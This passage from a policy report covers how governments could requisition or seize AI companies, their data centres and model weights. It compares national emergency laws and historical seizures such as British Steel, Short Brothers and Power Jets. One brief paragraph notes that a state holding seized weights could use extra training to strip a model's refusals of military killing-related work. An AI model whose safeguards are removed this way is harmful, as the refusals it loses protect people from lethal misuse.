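| Germany: Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz | State of defence or tension, or special consent of the Bundestag | Production, allocation and delivery of industrial goods and services | Federal government, by ordinance | Where the measure amounts to expropriation | None known |
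| China: National Defense Mobilization Law 2010 | Threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security, then a mobilization decision | Facilities, equipment, premises and other materials | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Damage and direct economic loss | None known |
| China: National Intelligence Law 2017 | None beyond the needs of intelligence work | Assistance; use of vehicles, communications equipment and premises | Intelligence agencies | Costs and losses from requisition | Not public |
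| Japan: Self-Defense Forces Act, article 103 | Order to defend against armed attack | Facilities, land, buildings, materials | Mainly prefectural governors, at the military's request | Ordinary losses | Never |
| South Korea: Requisition Act | War or a comparable emergency | Land, materials, facilities, rights | Defence ministry's requisition officers | Set under the act | None known recently |
| EU: Chips Act 2023 | Council activates a semiconductor crisis stage | Priority for chip orders at certain plants | European Commission | Fair and reasonable price | None known |
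| EU: Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act 2024 | Council activates an emergency mode | Requests for priority supply, which firms may decline | European Commission | Contract price | None known |

Only Britain's 2026 law expressly provides for taking a company's shares, although the Civil Contingencies Act also allows ministers to confiscate property outright. Most of the other laws provide for requisition and temporary seizure, letting a government use or control what a firm has while the owners keep title.

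The Civil Contingencies Act is the broadest of these laws. Part 2 lets ministers make by regulation any rule that an act of Parliament could make, if it is urgent, necessary and proportionate to the emergency. The emergency can arise abroad. The regulations last up to 30 days, but lapse sooner unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers may make new ones.

These time limits would protect a steelworks better than a model, because whatever officials have done under the regulations still stands after the regulations lapse. If officials copied a company's weights on the second day, the government could argue that it was entitled to keep the copy. But the maximum penalty under the regulations is three months in prison and a fine, which the directors of a determined company might risk. The regulations must also be compatible with the European Convention on Human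 Rights, under which a state can very rarely justify taking property without compensation.

No British government has made regulations under Part 2, even during the coronavirus pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), which asks for views on reforming the act, calls the powers a "last resort".

### France and Germany

In August 2023, France rewrote its requisition rules, some of which dated from 1877, as part of its military spending law for 2024 to 2030. A threat now need only be "foreseeable", so a government could act when war merely looked likely, as it does to the cabinet in the opening example. The council of ministers can requisition any person or company, and all the goods and services needed to meet the threat. The same law lets the state order defence suppliers to hold stocks and to put military contracts first, which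 is close to an American priority order. Compensation excludes the profit the owner could have made, so a company whose computers the army requisitioned for six months would recover its costs but not the profit from customers it lost.

German law sets more conditions on these powers. The Bundesleistungsgesetz, from the 1950s, allows requisition only where the state cannot reasonably meet its need in another way. The Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz, from the 1960s, is more useful for directing an industry, because it lets the government regulate what firms produce and to whom they deliver. Outside a state of defence, the main powers normally depend on a vote of the Bundestag. Declaring a "state of tension" takes two thirds of the votes cast, and the Bundestag has never done so, but it can generally activate a particular law by a simple majority.

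Under these texts, France could take over a data centre weeks or months before Germany could. The difference might disappear in a real crisis, because a Bundestag that expected an attack would probably vote quickly.

### China, Japan and South Korea

China's mobilization law resembles the European ones. It requires a formal decision by the Standing Committee of the national legislature, covers physical resources, and obliges the state to return what it took and pay for direct losses. Once mobilization begins, the government may also place whole industries under special control, including telecommunications and information networks.

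The National Intelligence Law matters more in peacetime. Article 7 requires every organisation to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. This duty applies without an emergency, and the law does not require the intelligence agency to go to court first. The duty plainly covers answering questions and giving access to premises, but its limits are unclear. It might cover an order to hand over a model's weights, but "assist" would have to be read very broadly to include training a new model.

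Beijing may seldom need either law. The Cairo Review lists other ways it can influence AI firms, including cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. It also points to the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025, which reaffirmed the place of private companies in the Chinese economy, and to official concern with pay, talent and the movement of researchers between firms and institutes. It argues that Beijing can compel firms to cooperate more easily than Washington can, but cannot compel them to perform at the frontier, and that a laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. This is a secondary account of Chinese policy and says little about what Beijing would do in a war, but it gives treaty partners a reason to look well beyond the requisition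 statutes when they assess China.

Japan's power is narrow. It depends on an order to defend the country against armed attack, which no prime minister has given, and it is designed for hospitals, land, buildings and supplies. South Korea's Requisition Act has a similar trigger but covers more, because it extends to "rights" as well as land, materials and facilities. A government lawyer would find it easier to argue that intellectual property falls under "rights" than under any of Japan's categories.

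### Priority orders in the European Union

A European state that renounced frontier AI would also be subject to two EU regulations, neither of which would help it much to build a model. The Chips Act allows the Commission, during a declared semiconductor crisis, to make factories prioritise particular orders of chips for critical sectors. This applies only to factories that received a special EU status or accepted the obligation as a condition of public funding. Since most of the leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, the Commission could use this power to speed up the supply of chips for cars or medical equipment, but not to supply a data centre with H100s.

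The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, is weaker still. The Commission had proposed binding priority orders, but the final text provides for priority-rated requests, which a company may decline. A company that accepts a request must carry it out. The regulation also leaves semiconductors to the Chips Act. To compel a company in the sense used here, a European government would have to rely on its national law.

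### Do these words cover software, weights and cloud services?

Every requisition law in the table that covers property covers data centres, because a data centre is a building full of equipment. Cloud computing is harder to classify under these laws, and model weights are harder still.

German law shows the problem most clearly. The Bundesleistungsgesetz applies to movable *Sachen*, and the German civil code defines a *Sache* as a physical object. Servers and disks qualify, but the weights stored on them do not. Officials could requisition a disk and read it, but the company could then reasonably argue that they had taken something the statute does not cover, and that it kept its copyright and trade secrets. China's mobilization law, which lists facilities, equipment, premises and "other materials", raises a similar doubt, although a Chinese company would be much less likely to win in court.

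French law causes the government less trouble, because *biens*, the word for goods in the 2023 text, ordinarily includes intangible property, and *services* easily covers rented computing. British ministers using the Civil Contingencies Act could avoid the question of whether weights are property by defining them as property in the regulations.

Legislators can extend a law to software in a few words. Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 states that the "materials" it covers include computer programs, and the government has since listed cloud software among the critical products whose supply it wants to secure. But the act works mainly through subsidies and voluntary company plans, and Japan's requisition law does not include software.

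The gap may matter less in practice, because an army that occupies a data centre where a company runs its model also gets a copy of the weights. Whether the army can use that copy depends on whether it is encrypted and who holds the keys. A requisition law that covers only objects gives officials no clear right to demand a key from an engineer. A law like the British steel act of 2025 would be more useful here, because it lets the minister require anyone on the premises, and anyone who deals with the company, to give whatever help the minister reasonably needs.

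Recent laws that do mention AI or data centres mostly serve other purposes:

- Japan's AI promotion law of May 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no penalties if they do not.
- China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to monitoring the risks.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since the same month, promotes AI data centres, and exempts AI that serves only defence or national security.
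- Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, brings large data centres under security regulation and would let ministers give regulated firms directions when a threat to their systems endangers national security.

None of these creates a power to requisition a model or order a training run. The British bill comes nearest, since it lets a minister give a data centre binding orders, but only about the security of the firm's systems. So for now, a government that wanted an AI company's capacity would have to apply an older law by analogy or pass a new one.

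### A missing power, supplied in a day

Britain recently showed how fast a parliament can do the latter. British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, in the north of England, has the country's last two working blast furnaces. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was losing £700,000 a day. On 25 March 2025 Jingye turned down a government offer of £500 million towards cleaner furnaces and told officials it would consult on closing the existing ones. Three days later officials advised ministers that there was no affordable way to keep making steel there. The business department then had neither a budget nor a legal power to intervene, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026).

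On 31 March the department learned that someone was cancelling or diverting the plant's orders of raw materials. A blast furnace that runs out of material and cools is very expensive to restart. The government offered to buy the materials itself, but could not reach an agreement with the company. On Friday 11 April it announced a recall of Parliament, and on Saturday both Houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025, which came into force the same day. Officials and their advisers from the accountancy firm EY were on the site that day, and they barred Jingye's representatives from it and cut off their access to the company's accounts.

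The government took control of the plant only twelve days after the first news of the diverted orders. In *Anything but Ironclad*, the Constitution Society, which studies the British constitution, notes that the text of the five-page act did not change between its introduction and its enactment. The society objects that the act lets ministers make what amounts to law through directions that Parliament never examines.

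Those five pages contain most of what a government would want for a temporary seizure. The minister may direct the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments and hand over information, and not to file for insolvency. If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks there is a risk that it will, the minister may do anything the company could do itself and may enter the site by force. Disobedience carries up to two years in prison. Compensation is left to the minister, who "may" pay it.

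Taking ownership of British Steel took longer. In *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership* (2026), published on 11 May, the government promised to nationalise the company only after a new act had passed and only if a public interest test was met. Ministers introduced the bill on 14 May and it became law on 15 July, according to the papers for UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026). The government then transferred the company outside working hours, and the state owned it by the next day. A minister apologised to the Commons because the regulations had come into force before MPs could see them, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026).

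The bill defined the public interest loosely, as something that "includes (but is not limited to)" certain aims. An amendment listed by Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates, would have replaced those words with "means". The government also had a comfortable majority. MPs voted 251 to 145 against a proposal to make ministers report first on the liabilities they were acquiring, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*.

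Jingye's compensation has not been settled. Ministers plan to have an independent valuer decide what the company is owed, and told the Commons that the amount "could be nil". Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reported that Jingye calls the offer "virtually zero" and has begun consultations under an investment treaty.

The plant has proved much harder to run than to take over. The National Audit Office found that by the end of January 2026 the department had issued 17 instructions and spent £377 million, and that output had missed its target in almost every week since the takeover. It attributed the missed targets partly to old equipment and unplanned stoppages. The cost had reached £555 million by July, according to Manx Radio's *British Steel taken into public ownership*. In the Commons debate after the transfer,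 a Liberal Democrat MP said that "owning a steel company is not the same as having steel capability", complaining that engineering firms still could not buy certain special grades of steel in Britain.

### Judging a state by its present laws

In late March 2025, a careful foreign analyst could have read Britain's statutes, and even its officials' own advice, and concluded that the government could not take control of British Steel. Within about two weeks that conclusion was wrong, because ministers had used a power that did not exist in March. The Civil Contingencies Act had provided broad powers for two decades, but the department evidently did not think it fitted the case.

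American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025) notes that Parliament had last extended the government's powers over an industry in this way during the 2008 financial crisis. Parliament took three days to pass the law used to nationalize the bank Northern Rock, and a valuer later decided that the shareholders' stake was worth nothing. Germany's constitution forbids laws that restrict basic rights in a single named case, yet in the spring of 2022 the country took only about a month to add powers of trusteeship and expropriation to its energy security law. By September it was using them on the German business of the Russian oil company Rosneft. Governments also revive forgotten laws, as the Dutch did in 2025 when they applied a 1952 statute to the chipmaker Nexperia.

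Lacking a requisition statute therefore delays a state by days or weeks if its government has a reliable majority, and perhaps by a few months if it does not. Training a frontier model commonly takes months, so legal preparation would seldom be the slowest part of conversion time. A treaty partner that ranked states by their requisition laws would be relying on something that changes faster than the number of chips or engineers.

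British Steel is in some ways an easier case than an AI company. Everybody wanted to keep the plant open, and the act allows directions only to secure the "continued and safe use" of existing assets. A similar act for AI would work well against a company that planned to switch off a model or close a data centre. A minister might also try to use it to order a training run, since directions can require assets to be used "in a specified way", but the company could argue that building something new is not continued use. Parliament could write the next act more broadly.

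AI model weights are also easier to move or destroy than a steelworks. Nobody could move the blast furnaces between the announcement on Friday and the vote on Saturday, but an AI company with a day's warning could send its weights abroad or delete them, and twelve days would give it ample time. Even at Scunthorpe, deliveries of raw materials, which could be moved, were going elsewhere before the government could act. Standing powers are therefore much more valuable to a government that wants weights than to one that wants buildings, because ministers can use them without announcing a bill first. A French decree or British emergency regulations could take effect before the company knew about them.

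This distinction also matters to the renouncing state. It gains little credit by repealing its emergency laws if its parliament could restore them within days, and it can fairly object if partners treat an old requisition law as evidence of bad faith when they could pass the same law themselves. But if it gave up the power to act against AI companies by decree, a future government would at least have to ask the legislature for that power in public, and treaty partners would learn of the plan when the company did.

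## What happened when states seized firms in wartime?

British Steel was a peacetime rescue of a failing plant. The ministers in the opening example would be acting under threat of war, and precedent seems to be on their side, since governments at war have taken over railways, factories and ships within days and then used them. Whether a seizure also produced what the government needed depended a good deal on who stayed to run the business and on whether the government wanted more of what the firm already made.

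| Episode | Time to gain control | Who ran the business | What owners got | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917–20 | Two days from proclamation | Company staff under a federal director general | Their average earlier income | Returned in March 1920 |
| US plants, 1941–45 | Often the same day | Usually the existing managers | They kept title and could sue for losses | Returned after weeks or months |
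| Short Brothers, Britain, 1943 | Six days from controller to full ownership | A new board under the same chairman | Market price, £1.47 million | The state kept the company |
| Merchant ships, Britain, 1982 | Days | Their own masters and crews | Payment for use | Returned, apart from losses |
| Five companies, Ukraine, 2022 | One day from decision | Defence Ministry | Nothing yet | Return or payment once martial law ends |

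### The American railroads

By late 1917 the US rail system was failing under wartime traffic, and goods sat waiting for trains. President Wilson proclaimed a federal takeover on 26 December, and the government took possession two days later, according to the National Constitution Center. Wilson could move this fast because Congress had given him the power in an army funding act the year before. The Federal Control Act, under which the government made compensation agreements with the companies, did not come until 21 March 1918, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

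The government rented the railroads without taking title to them, as Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*. It paid each company its average net operating income over the three years to June 1917, a guarantee that the magazine Financial History (2024) puts at just over $1 billion. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, became director general. He knew his officials could not direct more than two million railroad workers by themselves, so he relied on the companies' existing organisation. Walker Hines, who succeeded him in 1919, came from one of the railroads.

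The takeover helped partly because the government suspended antitrust and anti-pooling laws that had hindered rival companies from sharing traffic. The government also ordered locomotives and more than 100,000 cars built to standard designs that any line could use. The encyclopedia article *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* describes the railroads as functioning efficiently under federal control. But Congress could have suspended the same laws and left the companies in charge, so the episode is weaker evidence for federal management than it first appears.

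Control lasted 26 months, more than half of them after the armistice of November 1918. The companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, with six months of guaranteed profit and the promise of more than $530 million in federal money.

### Plants seized to end strikes

President Roosevelt seized dozens of businesses during the Second World War, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The exact total depends on how one counts, because a single order in 1943 covered thousands of coal mines. Ohly and Laurie's *Industrialists in Olive Drab*, an army history, covers the War Department's part in these seizures. According to a description of the book, the usual reason for a seizure was a labour dispute that threatened vital production.

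One of the first and simplest seizures came in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, at North American Aviation's military aircraft plant in Inglewood, California. Roosevelt sent in the army on 9 June, the fifth day of a strike there, and soldiers cleared the pickets that morning. An air corps officer took formal charge, while the company's managers kept running production. Most of the strikers returned within days, mediators worked out a pay settlement, and the army handed the plant back on 2 July, 23 days after it arrived. Robert Jackson defended the seizure as attorney general. He later wrote the opinion in the 1952 steel case that judges now follow.

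Roosevelt at first had no specific statute for seizing firms. Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act to provide one in June 1943, after about 1,200 strikes between December 1941 and the late summer of 1942. Few people liked the Act, and the National WWII Museum describes workers, union leaders, industrialists and politicians who thought it useless, harmful to labour relations or an overuse of presidential power.

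Roosevelt did not want to replace the people who knew how to run the plants. In one order, he instructed the Secretary of War to let the management continue "with its managerial functions to the maximum degree possible". The owners kept title, and courts handled their losses case by case. After the coal seizure, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the government owed one mining company about $2,200, the cost of a wage increase during federal control.

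Seizures went less smoothly when managers refused to help. Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, would not accept the government's labour rulings. The government seized the company in April 1944, and soldiers carried him out of his office. That seizure ended within weeks, but the dispute continued, and in December Roosevelt sent in the army. Avery's managers would not cooperate with the officers. A federal judge ruled the seizure unlawful, but an appeals court reversed the ruling, and the army stayed until October 1945. It spent almost ten months trying to run shops and warehouses, where the work was far easier to learn than AI research.

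Most of these seizures provide little evidence about whether a government can increase a firm's output. At Inglewood the army restored production that the strike had stopped. Almost any seizure that ends a strike will look effective compared with an idle factory. An AI company whose staff refused military work on principle would be harder to deal with, since a pay settlement would not remove their objection.

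### Short Brothers

The British government took over the aircraft maker Short Brothers because it thought the firm was badly run. The air force was satisfied with the firm's Stirling bomber and Sunderland flying boat, but Shorts built them slowly. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, Lord Geddes told the House of Lords that Shorts at one point needed about 120,000 hours of labour for each aircraft, when another firm needed 40,000 for a comparable one. Geddes thought its people were artists, like the finest coachbuilders, who could not adapt to mass production.

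Ministers tried milder remedies first. Two outside investigators reported that the company could not carry on as it was. Oswald Short, the last of the founding brothers, resigned as chairman in January 1943, according to *Short Brothers and Harland* in Grace's Guide. The board rejected the ministry's candidate to replace him and chose Sir Frederick Heaton, an experienced businessman, but then overruled his proposals for reform.

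On 17 March 1943 Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, appointed a controller at Short Brothers. On 23 March he transferred all the firm's shares to nominees of his ministry under the *Short Brothers (Rochester & Bedford) Limited (Transfer of Shares) Order, 1943*, printed in The Edinburgh Gazette (1943). Attempts to avoid this change of ownership had gone on for much longer than those six days.

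Cripps told MPs that he had not requisitioned the company and paid a rent because the power to requisition covered physical assets but not the business (Hansard, 1943). He needed the shares because the directors were the obstacle and shareholders appointed them. Similarly, a government that requisitioned an AI company's data centre would have the machines, but the company's board would still decide what the researchers worked on.

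Cripps replaced the board but kept Heaton as chairman. He told Parliament that the firm delivered 69 percent more aircraft in the year to the end of March 1944 than in the year before, with fewer workers on average (Hansard, 1944). A switch between mass production and prototypes could have distorted the comparison, but his deputy later denied that the firm had made one.

This is the best evidence in the five episodes that a takeover can raise output, but the figure came from the minister who had ordered the takeover, and nobody knows what Heaton would have achieved if the old board had let him try. Shorts also had much room to improve. If it still needed 120,000 hours per aircraft before the takeover, a 69 percent rise in output from the same workforce would have cut that to about 71,000, still far above the other firm's 40,000. The new managers were catching up with methods that competitors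 already used. A government that took over an AI company behind the frontier might hope for a similar gain, but only if it could find managers who knew what the leading companies did differently.

According to Hansard (1943), the Treasury set the price at 29 shillings and 3 pence for each ordinary share, the middle of the stock-market quotations on the day the controller went in. The shareholders disputed this for years. Their case reached the Court of Appeal as *Short v Treasury Commissioners*, where they argued in effect that someone who takes every share should pay for the whole business. The court held that shareholders are not, in law, part owners of a company's business. A Treasury list in Hansard (1952) still shows the original prices, with a total of £1,472,182. English law thus let the state acquire complete control without paying extra for it, which supports Porcaro's argument that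 control can be cheap, although the ruling would not bind an American court.

Some MPs wanted a promise that the owners would get their company back. Cripps refused because the regulation did not provide for its return. The state had taken the shares in 1943 to deal with a wartime production problem, and it still held most of them in 1952.

### Merchant ships for the Falklands

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and Britain had too few naval transports to carry an army 8,000 miles. On the evening of 4 April the government obtained an order allowing it to requisition merchant ships. It relied on the royal prerogative, an executive power that needs no new act of Parliament, according to the British commander's despatch in The London Gazette (1982). The liner *Canberra* and the ferry *Elk* sailed from Southampton on 9 April, as Messinger records in *Ships Taken Up From Trade*.

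The government had requisitioned 20 ships by 6 May, according to Hansard (1982), and it chartered others, many of them tankers, by ordinary contract. By the Argentine surrender in mid-June, 40 merchant ships totalling more than 500,000 tons had reached the South Atlantic, according to the *Battle Atlas of the Falklands War 1982*.

Shipyards adapted the requisitioned ships quickly. The government requisitioned *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship laid up on the River Mersey, on 14 April, and she left Liverpool for the naval dockyard at Plymouth the next day, according to Historical RFA's *RFA Personnel on STUFT Ships*. Workers there turned her into a helicopter and aircraft transport in about ten days. Think Defence records that she set off for the South Atlantic on 25 April with Chinook and Wessex helicopters aboard. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the longest conversion took only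 16 days, but the haste led to imperfect designs. *Atlantic Conveyor* sailed without decoys or missile defences of her own. An Argentine missile hit her on 25 May, killing twelve people and destroying most of the helicopters still aboard.

The ships came with crews who knew how to sail them. The commander wrote that the operation "could not have been mounted without the wholehearted co-operation" of the owners, masters and crews, as well as the trade department. According to P&O Heritage, 860 crew members at the shipping company P&O volunteered. The owners kept title, and the government paid them for the use of the ships. *Canberra* came home on 11 July after 94 days, though some tankers stayed under government charter much longer.

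Of the five episodes, this one comes closest to what a government would want from an AI company, because the state took civilian assets, modified them and put them to military use within weeks. But the shipyards were adding helicopter decks, radios and fuelling gear to ships that could already do most of what the navy needed, and the navy already knew how it wanted to use them. The public also largely supported the war, which mattered because crews who refused to sail would have been much harder to replace than equipment.

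### Five companies in Ukraine

On 5 November 2022, more than eight months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's military leadership under President Zelensky decided to take over five companies: Motor Sich (aircraft engines), AvtoKrAZ (trucks), Zaporizhtransformator (electrical transformers), Ukrnafta (oil production) and Ukrtatnafta (oil refining). The government acted under a 2012 law on taking property under martial law, according to *Assets of strategically important enterprises have been alienated into state ownership* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2022). The state took the shares on 6 November and announced the takeover the next day. Safronova (2022) reported that the securities commission issued its order for the Motor Sich and Ukrnafta shares on 6 November.

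Ukrainian ministers disagreed about whether the seizure was a nationalization. Defence Minister Oleksii Reznikov said it was "not a nationalization" and that the owners would get their companies back after martial law, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Defense Ministry uses martial law to seize oligarchs' assets* (2022). Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal said the state had nationalized the shares, the transport portal CFTS reported. The security council said only that the owners "may" get the assets back or receive their value. Shmyhal was right by the definitions used in this report, because ownership passed to the state.

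The Defence Ministry took over management of the companies, and Reznikov said they would help supply the army with fuel and repair its equipment, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Russian missiles had already badly damaged Ukrtatnafta's plant, AvtoKrAZ was losing money and Zaporizhtransformator was bankrupt. Two weeks before the takeover, the authorities had arrested the head of Motor Sich, Viacheslav Bohuslaiev, on suspicion of supplying engines for Russian attack helicopters. Andriy Boytsun, who edits a newsletter on Ukrainian state companies, told the Kyiv Independent that the state would not be able to manage such assets in wartime.

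The public record is too thin to show whether he was right. Ukrnafta reported modest growth in oil and gas output in 2023, but the state already owned just over half of it before the seizure. Little is public about how many engines Motor Sich has made since, as one would expect of an arms factory within range of Russian missiles. In July 2026 the Ukrainian magazine *Focus* reported an allegation by the investigative group Stop Corruption that the takeover of Motor Sich may have served to establish informal control over it (Berezhna, 2026). No court has established this. The seizure had a more certain defensive benefit, because it removed Motor Sich from the control of owners and managers whom the government suspected of helping the enemy. A state might likewise seize an AI company to deny its models to someone else, and would then care much less about how well the company worked afterwards.

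### Making more of the same and making something new

None of these seizures gave the government a fundamentally new product. The railroads kept carrying freight, and Inglewood kept building aircraft. Shorts delivered more aircraft of the kinds it already made, and *Canberra* still carried passengers, who were now troops.

Britain's experience with tanks shows how much harder a new product can be to make. Before and during the Second World War, officials asked car makers and locomotive builders to produce tanks. They expected the car makers to understand engines and gearboxes, and the locomotive builders to know how to assemble very heavy vehicles. Both industries "had everything to learn about tank production", according to *Government and Industry*, a chapter of M. M. Postan's official history of British war production. Difficulties with design and production lasted through the first three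 or four years of the war. The firms were willing to help and worked under paid contracts, so seizing them would not have helped them learn any faster.

The same chapter also has evidence that state ownership need not prevent good work. The government's own ordnance factories had made the first batches of many new weapons, and in 1943 their engineers, who had years of varied and difficult work behind them, managed a difficult conversion of American Sherman tanks to take a larger British gun. Britain also built "agency factories", which the state owned and private firms managed for a fee. The Air Ministry complained in 1940 that managers of these factories had too little reason to be efficient, but the committee that heard the complaint could not name one that performed worse than the average commercial factory. By March 1945 the supply ministries had 265 agency factories. A government with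 its own data centre could make the same arrangement with a cooperative AI company, without seizing anything.

People at the time doubted the state's abilities most in aircraft design. Lord Brabazon, a former Minister of Aircraft Production who supported the Shorts takeover, warned the Lords that a young industry needed imagination and a willingness to take risks, and that civil servants who tried to run it would fail. He cited France, which had nationalized much of its aircraft industry in 1936 and, he said, had produced no machines worth anything since. That was unfair, because one of the nationalized companies built the Dewoitine D.520, probably the best French fighter of 1940. But it arrived too late and in too small numbers to change the campaign, so the French case still offers little reassurance to a government that needs results quickly.

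An AI company could face demands at either end of this range. Running its existing model on its existing computers for the army would be continued production, and the wartime record suggests that a government could get this within days if the staff cooperated. Adapting the model to military data and networks is more like fitting out *Atlantic Conveyor*. It is feasible in weeks, but the hurried version might lack something important. A new frontier model is harder to classify. It might be continued production for a company that has just trained one, though each generation changes enough that last year's methods may not work. For the company in the mid-sized state, which has never reached the frontier, building one would be closer to a locomotive builder making a tank.

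### Are the famous cases typical?

Shorts is well documented because the case was unusual and MPs and peers argued about it repeatedly. The Ministry of Aircraft Production set aside a board of directors only once, at Shorts in March 1943, according to *Government and Industry*. In several other firms, the ministry's administrators took over management without any change of ownership. The Ministry of Supply, which equipped the army, had put controllers into 17 firms by May 1943 and had already withdrawn 15 of those controllers, according to Hansard (1943). Asked whether such action would double production, the minister replied only that production had "gained by it". At their peak, state enterprises and agency factories together employed less than a quarter of the workers in British war industry, and the rest worked for private firms under contract and close supervision.

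Governments also tend to intervene when a firm is at its worst, during a strike, a traffic jam or a management crisis. Output will often rise from there whoever is in charge, and the ministers who ordered the takeover then announce the improvement. Failures are easier to overlook, particularly where no parliament or court demands an account. The record may also understate the effect of seizure powers, because when a threat of seizure works, there is no seizure for historians to study.

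The largest gap in the record is for firms that governments wanted mainly for what their designers might invent next. The jet-engine company Power Jets and the German aircraft maker Junkers are examples, but strike-bound factories and requisitioned ships are much more common. Treaty partners who estimate conversion time from the common cases would probably underestimate it. A renouncing state would also have a weak argument if it cited those cases to show that it could not take control of its AI company, because they show that governments can take control of a firm very quickly, often without losing the people who run it.

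## Would a seized AI company still be able to build frontier models?

The wartime record suggests that a government could have a seized company's existing models working for the army within days, if a few engineers helped. Building a new frontier model is much less certain, because it takes researchers, who can resign, and many governments have little power to stop them. Power Jets, the company that built Britain's first jet engine, is a closer precedent than the factories and ships. The state bought it in 1944, and its leading engineers resigned two years later.

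If the staff neither welcomed the seizure nor sabotaged it, the four parts of corporate capacity might develop roughly as follows.

| | First day | After a month | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Running, if the technicians stay | Moved from customers' work to the state's | Still useful, but with few additions |
| Weights | Usable with the keys, the software and some operators | Adapted to military data | Outdated, unless rivals have stopped too |
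| People | Nearly all still employed | Working more slowly; some senior people leaving | A working team or a remnant |
| Know-how | Whatever the company wrote down | Partly passed on, if staff will teach | Enough for a new model only if the core team stayed |

### Using what the company has already built

Of an AI company's assets, chips would lose the least usefulness in a change of control. Jhallard, the former laboratory employee who doubts that nationalization would work, thinks a government could hand existing data centres to a new user within weeks if that user knows how to run them. New chips take months or years to arrive. If the company rents its hardware, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the government would also have to order the cloud company to keep the machines running.

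The simplest way to use seized weights is to keep running them on the company's servers. These already have the decryption keys and the serving software, which splits a large model across many chips and feeds it users' requests. Officials would only have to tell the operators to open accounts for the army and ignore the usual terms of service. Moving a copy to a military data centre is harder, because someone has to hand over the keys, adapt the software to the army's chips and repair it when it fails. That might take a few dozen willing engineers, far fewer than building a new model would. A foreign owner might also be able to disable the model from abroad.

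A working model may still refuse some of the army's requests. In jhallard's hypothetical example of how coercion could go wrong, the Pentagon obtains the latest Claude without contractual limits, but the model refuses work connected with automated killing because of its training. This obstacle is probably smaller than jhallard suggests. Researchers have repeatedly used modest extra training to stop openly downloadable models from refusing requests. A state with the weights could try the same methods, though they might make the model worse at other things.

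Jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the best commercial models within about three months, and thinks that within a year it might be worse than what hobbyists can run at home. But a model falls behind only because other developers release better ones. If an agreement stopped frontier work in all the leading countries, an old model would keep its relative value much longer, and so would the option of seizing it. Treaty partners therefore cannot assume that a renouncing state's older models will soon be harmless, especially if the agreement works well.

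### What a new model requires

To train a new model, a team needs to know which data helped last time, which parts of the code are fragile and what the early signs of failure are. The company's files contain some of this, but Jhallard argues that much of the most valuable knowledge is unwritten, and that even the people who have it work partly by guesswork. Experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and it can take long study to understand why an ordinary training run disappointed. Each choice also limits later ones, since a company that commits to one design builds its computers and expertise around it.

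The second part of the argument is that researchers may not be willing to work for a seized company. Many of the most important ones are already rich, and some chose their employer for its mission. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they can join a rival immediately. A new board also cannot make those who stay work 80 hours a week or care about the result.

Jhallard traces how a company might decline under such pressure. At first nobody outside the company notices. Staff stop working late and write memos to protect themselves, and the special version the government ordered takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with safety staff. Managers reorganise the teams those people left, which slows everyone else. Security clearances limit which staff may talk to each other. Investors and customers grow nervous,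 and the company loses money and the user data that improves its next model. The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This is a thought experiment by someone with inside experience, and no government has yet tested it by seizing a frontier laboratory. Its financial steps don't fit a wartime seizure well, because a state that badly wanted a model could pay the company's bills itself. Jhallard also imagines a peacetime dispute between an American company and its government, in which many employees would side with the company. Researchers whose country faced invasion might instead work harder than before.

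The part about unwritten knowledge is more persuasive, especially for a company that has stopped frontier work. Under a territorial renunciation, the researchers would have spent years on permitted projects while the methods they remembered went out of date. Those who most wanted to do frontier work might have moved abroad long before any crisis. A state that kept this promise for five years would probably have much less know-how to seize than one would expect from its list of AI employees.

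### Power Jets

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, founded Power Jets with several partners in 1936 to develop his design for a jet engine. The government became the company's main funder and eventually its only customer. According to the chronology *Power Jets a brief resumé*, the ministry decided in April 1940 that Power Jets should do research while larger firms made the engines. The ministry relaxed this division in October 1941, when it let the company make experimental engines and authorised a new factory for it.

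In April 1943, Whittle himself proposed nationalizing the whole jet-engine industry. He argued that private investors had taken risks only in Power Jets, while other companies received its patents and know-how along with government contracts. Stafford Cripps, the minister who had taken over Short Brothers in March, chose to nationalize only Power Jets.

Cripps did not need a requisition order, because the state had paid for the factory. By his own account in Hansard (1944), he told the directors that the government would soon take the building back for a national research centre, and that the company could either sit idle until the end of the war or be bought out. They chose to sell. The ministry refused to let an arbitrator set the price, and the private shareholders received £135,563 10s., according to Grace's Guide. Whittle had already given his own shares to the state. A government that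 owns the data centre an AI company works in could put its directors in much the same position.

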